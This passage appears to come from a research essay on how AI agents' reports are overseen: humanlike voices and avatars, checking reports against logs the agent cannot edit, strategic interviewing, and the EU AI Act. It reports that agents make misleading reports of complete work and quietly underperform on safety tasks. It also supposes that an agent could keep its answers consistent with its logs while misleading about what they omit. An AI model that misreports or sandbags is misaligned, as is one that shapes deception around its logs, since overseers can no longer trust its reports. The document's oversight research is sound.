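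Gulati and Oliver (2026) argue in *Why do we Trust Chatbots?* that plain text chat can also create unearned trust, because fluent writing seems intelligent and users see no face that might be judging them. They suggest that adding an avatar might even lower trust. They offer no data, but their argument fits the finding that people who typed to ChatGPT disclosed more about themselves than people who spoke to it. Some users also say they would accept less accuracy. In *Personality over Precision*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2025) asked 173 people whether they preferred ChatGPT to Google for being humanlike "despite incorrect or misleading information". People who used both every day agreed more than people who used only Google daily (3.52 against 2.72 on a five-point scale). The survey measured preferences, and people who prefer ChatGPT may still catch its errors.

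A plain voice would remove most of the tone that could make a false report sound assured, and switching to one usually takes only a change of settings. There is little evidence that it helps. The experiment with a symptom checker found no significant difference between a humanlike and a machine-like voice in how often people followed the advice. Precaution is a better reason to choose a plain voice, because it leaves a system little room to sound more confident when it is wrong.

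The main evidence for using a non-human face is the anime-face result from Hakodate, which was too fragile to support a policy. A cartoon's smile can also reassure people. Designers have little other guidance. Díaz, Shelby and colleagues (2025) held focus groups with 30 technology workers in late 2023 and wrote in *How Tech Workers Contend with Hazards of Humanlikeness in Generative AI* that the industry had no accepted standards for managing the hazards of humanlike features.

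### Checking reports against records

Those three choices are all meant to improve a judgment about how a report sounds or reads. Checking the report against a record of the work replaces that judgment with evidence. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents had to review sets of files, and in 67.9% of runs they left at least one required file entirely unread. Depending on the model, between 59% and 96% of the incomplete runs ended in a misleading report, which either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap. The agent's own record showed which files it had opened. In OpenAI's report *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), the evidence that a model was quietly doing worse work also came from comparing what it completed on matched tasks.

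Reviewers need a record that the agent can't alter. If the agent can edit the transcript, a reviewer who trusts it is still relying on the agent's own account. *Truthgate* (2026) describes a system that reruns the tests on a separate machine and uses a program outside the agent's working environment to keep a signed log of the agent's actions.

Building such a record takes engineering work, and reading it takes time. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* gives a rough idea of what the alternative costs. Dealing with an unfaithful report took 4.3 further messages from the user and 12.7 minutes on average. If 5% of reports are unfaithful, that comes to

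0.05 × 12.7 ≈ 0.64 minutes,

or 38 seconds per report. On this count alone, a manual check that takes longer than 38 seconds would not pay for itself. The figure covers only falsehoods that the agent later admitted, though, and an undetected one may cost far more. It is still a good argument for letting a program do the first comparison.

Suppose that such a program flags 90% of false reports and 2% of honest ones. Out of 1,000 reports, 50 of them false, it would flag 45 false reports and 19 honest ones. A reviewer who checked the logs for those 64 reports would find the 45 false ones, compared with about three if the 64 were picked at random. A reviewer who judged by manner, as accurately as Bond and DePaulo's average judge, and checked the logs for 64 of the reports that seemed dishonest would find about four. The program's error rates are invented, but even a much less accurate program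 would do better than a reviewer relying on manner.

People may disregard an automated check for deception. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people used an AI lie detector to help them judge whether statements were deceptive. A randomly chosen lie had a 90% chance of getting a higher deceptiveness score than a randomly chosen truth when the detector worked alone, but only a 76% chance when people who had seen its verdicts did the scoring. The corresponding d′ values were 1.8 and 1.0, so people lost nearly half of the tool's ability to tell lies from truths. A check on an agent's report should therefore probably display the line of the log that contradicts the report, which is harder to dismiss than an accusation.

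People can use a log to check whether a test failed, but not to settle whether a design is sound or whether an argument about a disputed question is honest. For such claims, a second AI system can argue the other side, and it has a reason to point out what the first one omitted. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reviews experiments in which a single AI adviser argued for one answer and was right half the time. Judges agreed more with stronger advisers and became less accurate. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), judges' accuracy on claims about COVID-19 rose only from 60.0% to 61.3% when a single adviser took the judges' side. They did better after a debate between two AI systems.

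### Asking before revealing the evidence

Interviewers can use a record to draw out a lie as well as to refute it. In a technique called the strategic use of evidence, the interviewer holds back the evidence, asks the suspect for an open-ended account, and then asks questions that cover the evidence without revealing it. Suppose a suspect's fingerprints are on a stolen briefcase. An innocent person who moved the briefcase will probably mention it. A thief, who does not know about the fingerprints, may deny going near it. The interviewer can then judge whether the account fits the evidence and ignore how the suspect looks.

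In *Strategic Use of Evidence During Police Interviews* (Hartwig, Granhag and colleagues, 2006), 82 police trainees each interviewed a student who was either guilty or innocent of a mock theft. Trainees who had been taught to use evidence strategically judged 85.4% of the suspects correctly, compared with 56.1% for the others. Few lie detection experiments report a gain this large. The technique created a strong cue to deception, whereas ordinary interviews provide only weak ones. To use it, interviewers need independent evidence and time to prepare and conduct the interview.

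The festival players could ask about access logs and timestamps, but both agents knew the shared facts of the story, and the players had no evidence to contradict a false answer. That may be why factual questions did not help them.

If a coding agent's log shows that the final test failed, contrary to the agent's report, a reviewer could ask, "Which tests did you run last, and what did each one return?" before mentioning the failure. The log is enough to prove that the report was false, but the answer helps to show why. If the agent now reports the failure, its earlier summary may have been careless. If it describes a successful run in detail while the failure is still in its working memory, carelessness is a less likely explanation.

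The strategic use of evidence works on suspects who don't know what evidence the interviewer has, which is a serious obstacle to using it on AI agents. An agent may know that its work is logged and may have access to the whole log. It could then keep its answers consistent with every recorded fact and mislead only about things the log does not cover. No experiment seems to have tested the technique on AI systems.

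### What a voice or avatar can still offer

A voice may work better than text for reviewers who are blind or read with difficulty, and for people whose hands and eyes are busy, such as a technician supervising a robot. Requiring them to read first would be a barrier, so they need a different safeguard, such as a plain voice that can repeat any sentence on request and reads out the relevant log entries.

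Most people talk faster than they type, so a reviewer can question a system more quickly aloud. But written answers are quicker to take in, because most people read faster than a synthetic voice speaks and can skim a page for the number they need. Spoken questions with written answers would keep both advantages. An avatar does little to speed this up unless its gaze or gestures direct attention to something useful, such as a failed test on a shared screen.

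### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers human oversight of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. Providers must design these systems, including their interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output), and override or stop the system. An avatar that made reviewers worse at spotting false reports would be hard to reconcile with this duty, although Article 14 does not mention faces or voices and sets no test of how well overseers detect deception. The article would usually not apply to an ordinary coding agent.

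These duties do not apply yet. An amendment postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (*The National Law Review*, July 2026).

Article 50 applies much more widely. Since 2 August 2026, it has required providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to make sure those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. Anyone who uses AI to produce a deepfake, a realistic imitation that people could mistake for a real recording, must also disclose that they used AI.

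A notice that a chatbot is an AI tells most users something they already know. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), 98% of participants who saw no label knew afterwards that they had talked to a chatbot. In *The DeepSpeak-Agentic Dataset* (2026), 80.5% of people who talked to a video avatar said they had realised within ten seconds that it was an AI.

Disclosing what a system is trying to do may be more useful. *Toward Meaningful Transparency* reports that disclosing a chatbot's persuasive intent made it less persuasive. Salvi and colleagues found less benefit. A warning and a "Sponsored" label lowered the share of people choosing a sponsored book only from 61.2% to 55.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. Neither kind of notice identifies which statements are false. At best, it makes evaluators more suspicious of everything (a lower c). The law does not require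 a system to flag its own doubtful claims.

### A direct test

An experiment could settle much of this by presenting identical AI statements as text, voice or an avatar. The statements could be coding agents' reports on real tasks, each with a log that the agent could not edit. A report would count as deceptive only if the log showed that the agent had found the opposite of what it claimed. The researchers would match these with honest reports of similar length and difficulty, and have an independent reviewer confirm which reports were deceptive. They would also need a pilot to find reports that readers judge correctly about 60% of the time, so that accuracy has room to fall in the other formats.

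Each participant would see one format. Expression matters only where there is some, so the design has six conditions:

| Format | Expression |
|---|---|
| Text | None |
| Plain voice | None |
| Humanlike voice | Neutral |
| Humanlike voice | Misleading |
| Avatar with the same humanlike voice | Neutral |
| Avatar with the same humanlike voice | Misleading |

In the misleading versions, the speaker would seem confident during deceptive reports and hesitant during honest ones. The avatar would use the same recordings as the humanlike voice, so any difference between the two must come from the face. Hamada and Gu also suggest using recorded audio to measure an avatar's direct effect, because a live conversation can change with the format. Their software can add a still or moving avatar to a voice without altering the sound.

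The main outcomes would be d′ and c. For a judge with no bias, a fall from 60% to 55% correct halves d′, from 0.51 to 0.25. With the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the number of independent judgments needed in each condition is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.55 × 0.45) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,530

If each participant judges 20 reports and any two of that person's results have a correlation of 0.02, the number of judgments needed per condition rises by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.02 = 1.38, to about 2,110. That means 106 people per condition and 636 in all, which is affordable for an online study. Detecting a loss of 2.6 points, the rough estimate from the experiments with human speakers, would require about 5,600 independent judgments per condition. Testing whether misleading expression does more harm with a face than with a voice alone would require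 twice as many judgments per condition as detecting a difference of the same size between two conditions.

A study needs enough reports as well as enough people. Using the same reports in every condition keeps their general difficulty equal across conditions, but an avatar might make people less accurate on some reports and not others. A hundred or more reports would give a fair sample, and the analysis should treat both people and reports as samples from larger populations.

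Two additions would bring the experiment closer to real oversight. First, another group could read text that appears and vanishes at the speed of speech. If their d′ fell to the listeners' level, the loss would come from being unable to reread, not from the voice. Second, participants could handle routine reports in a separate session, without being asked to judge honesty. Only 5% of the reports would be deceptive, and participants could press a button to open the log, which would take a little extra time. The researchers would record how often people opened the log and how often they accepted a false report. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a study of manipulative chatbots, similarly measures whether people notice manipulation separately from whether they go along with it.

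The remedy would depend on the results. If the neutral avatar lowered d′, the face itself would be a distraction, and reviewers should work without it. If only the misleading versions lowered d′, developers could keep the face and fix its expression. If the avatar raised c without changing d′, a warning might be enough in the first session. If people with an avatar opened the log less often in the second session, a warning would do little there, and the log check should run automatically.
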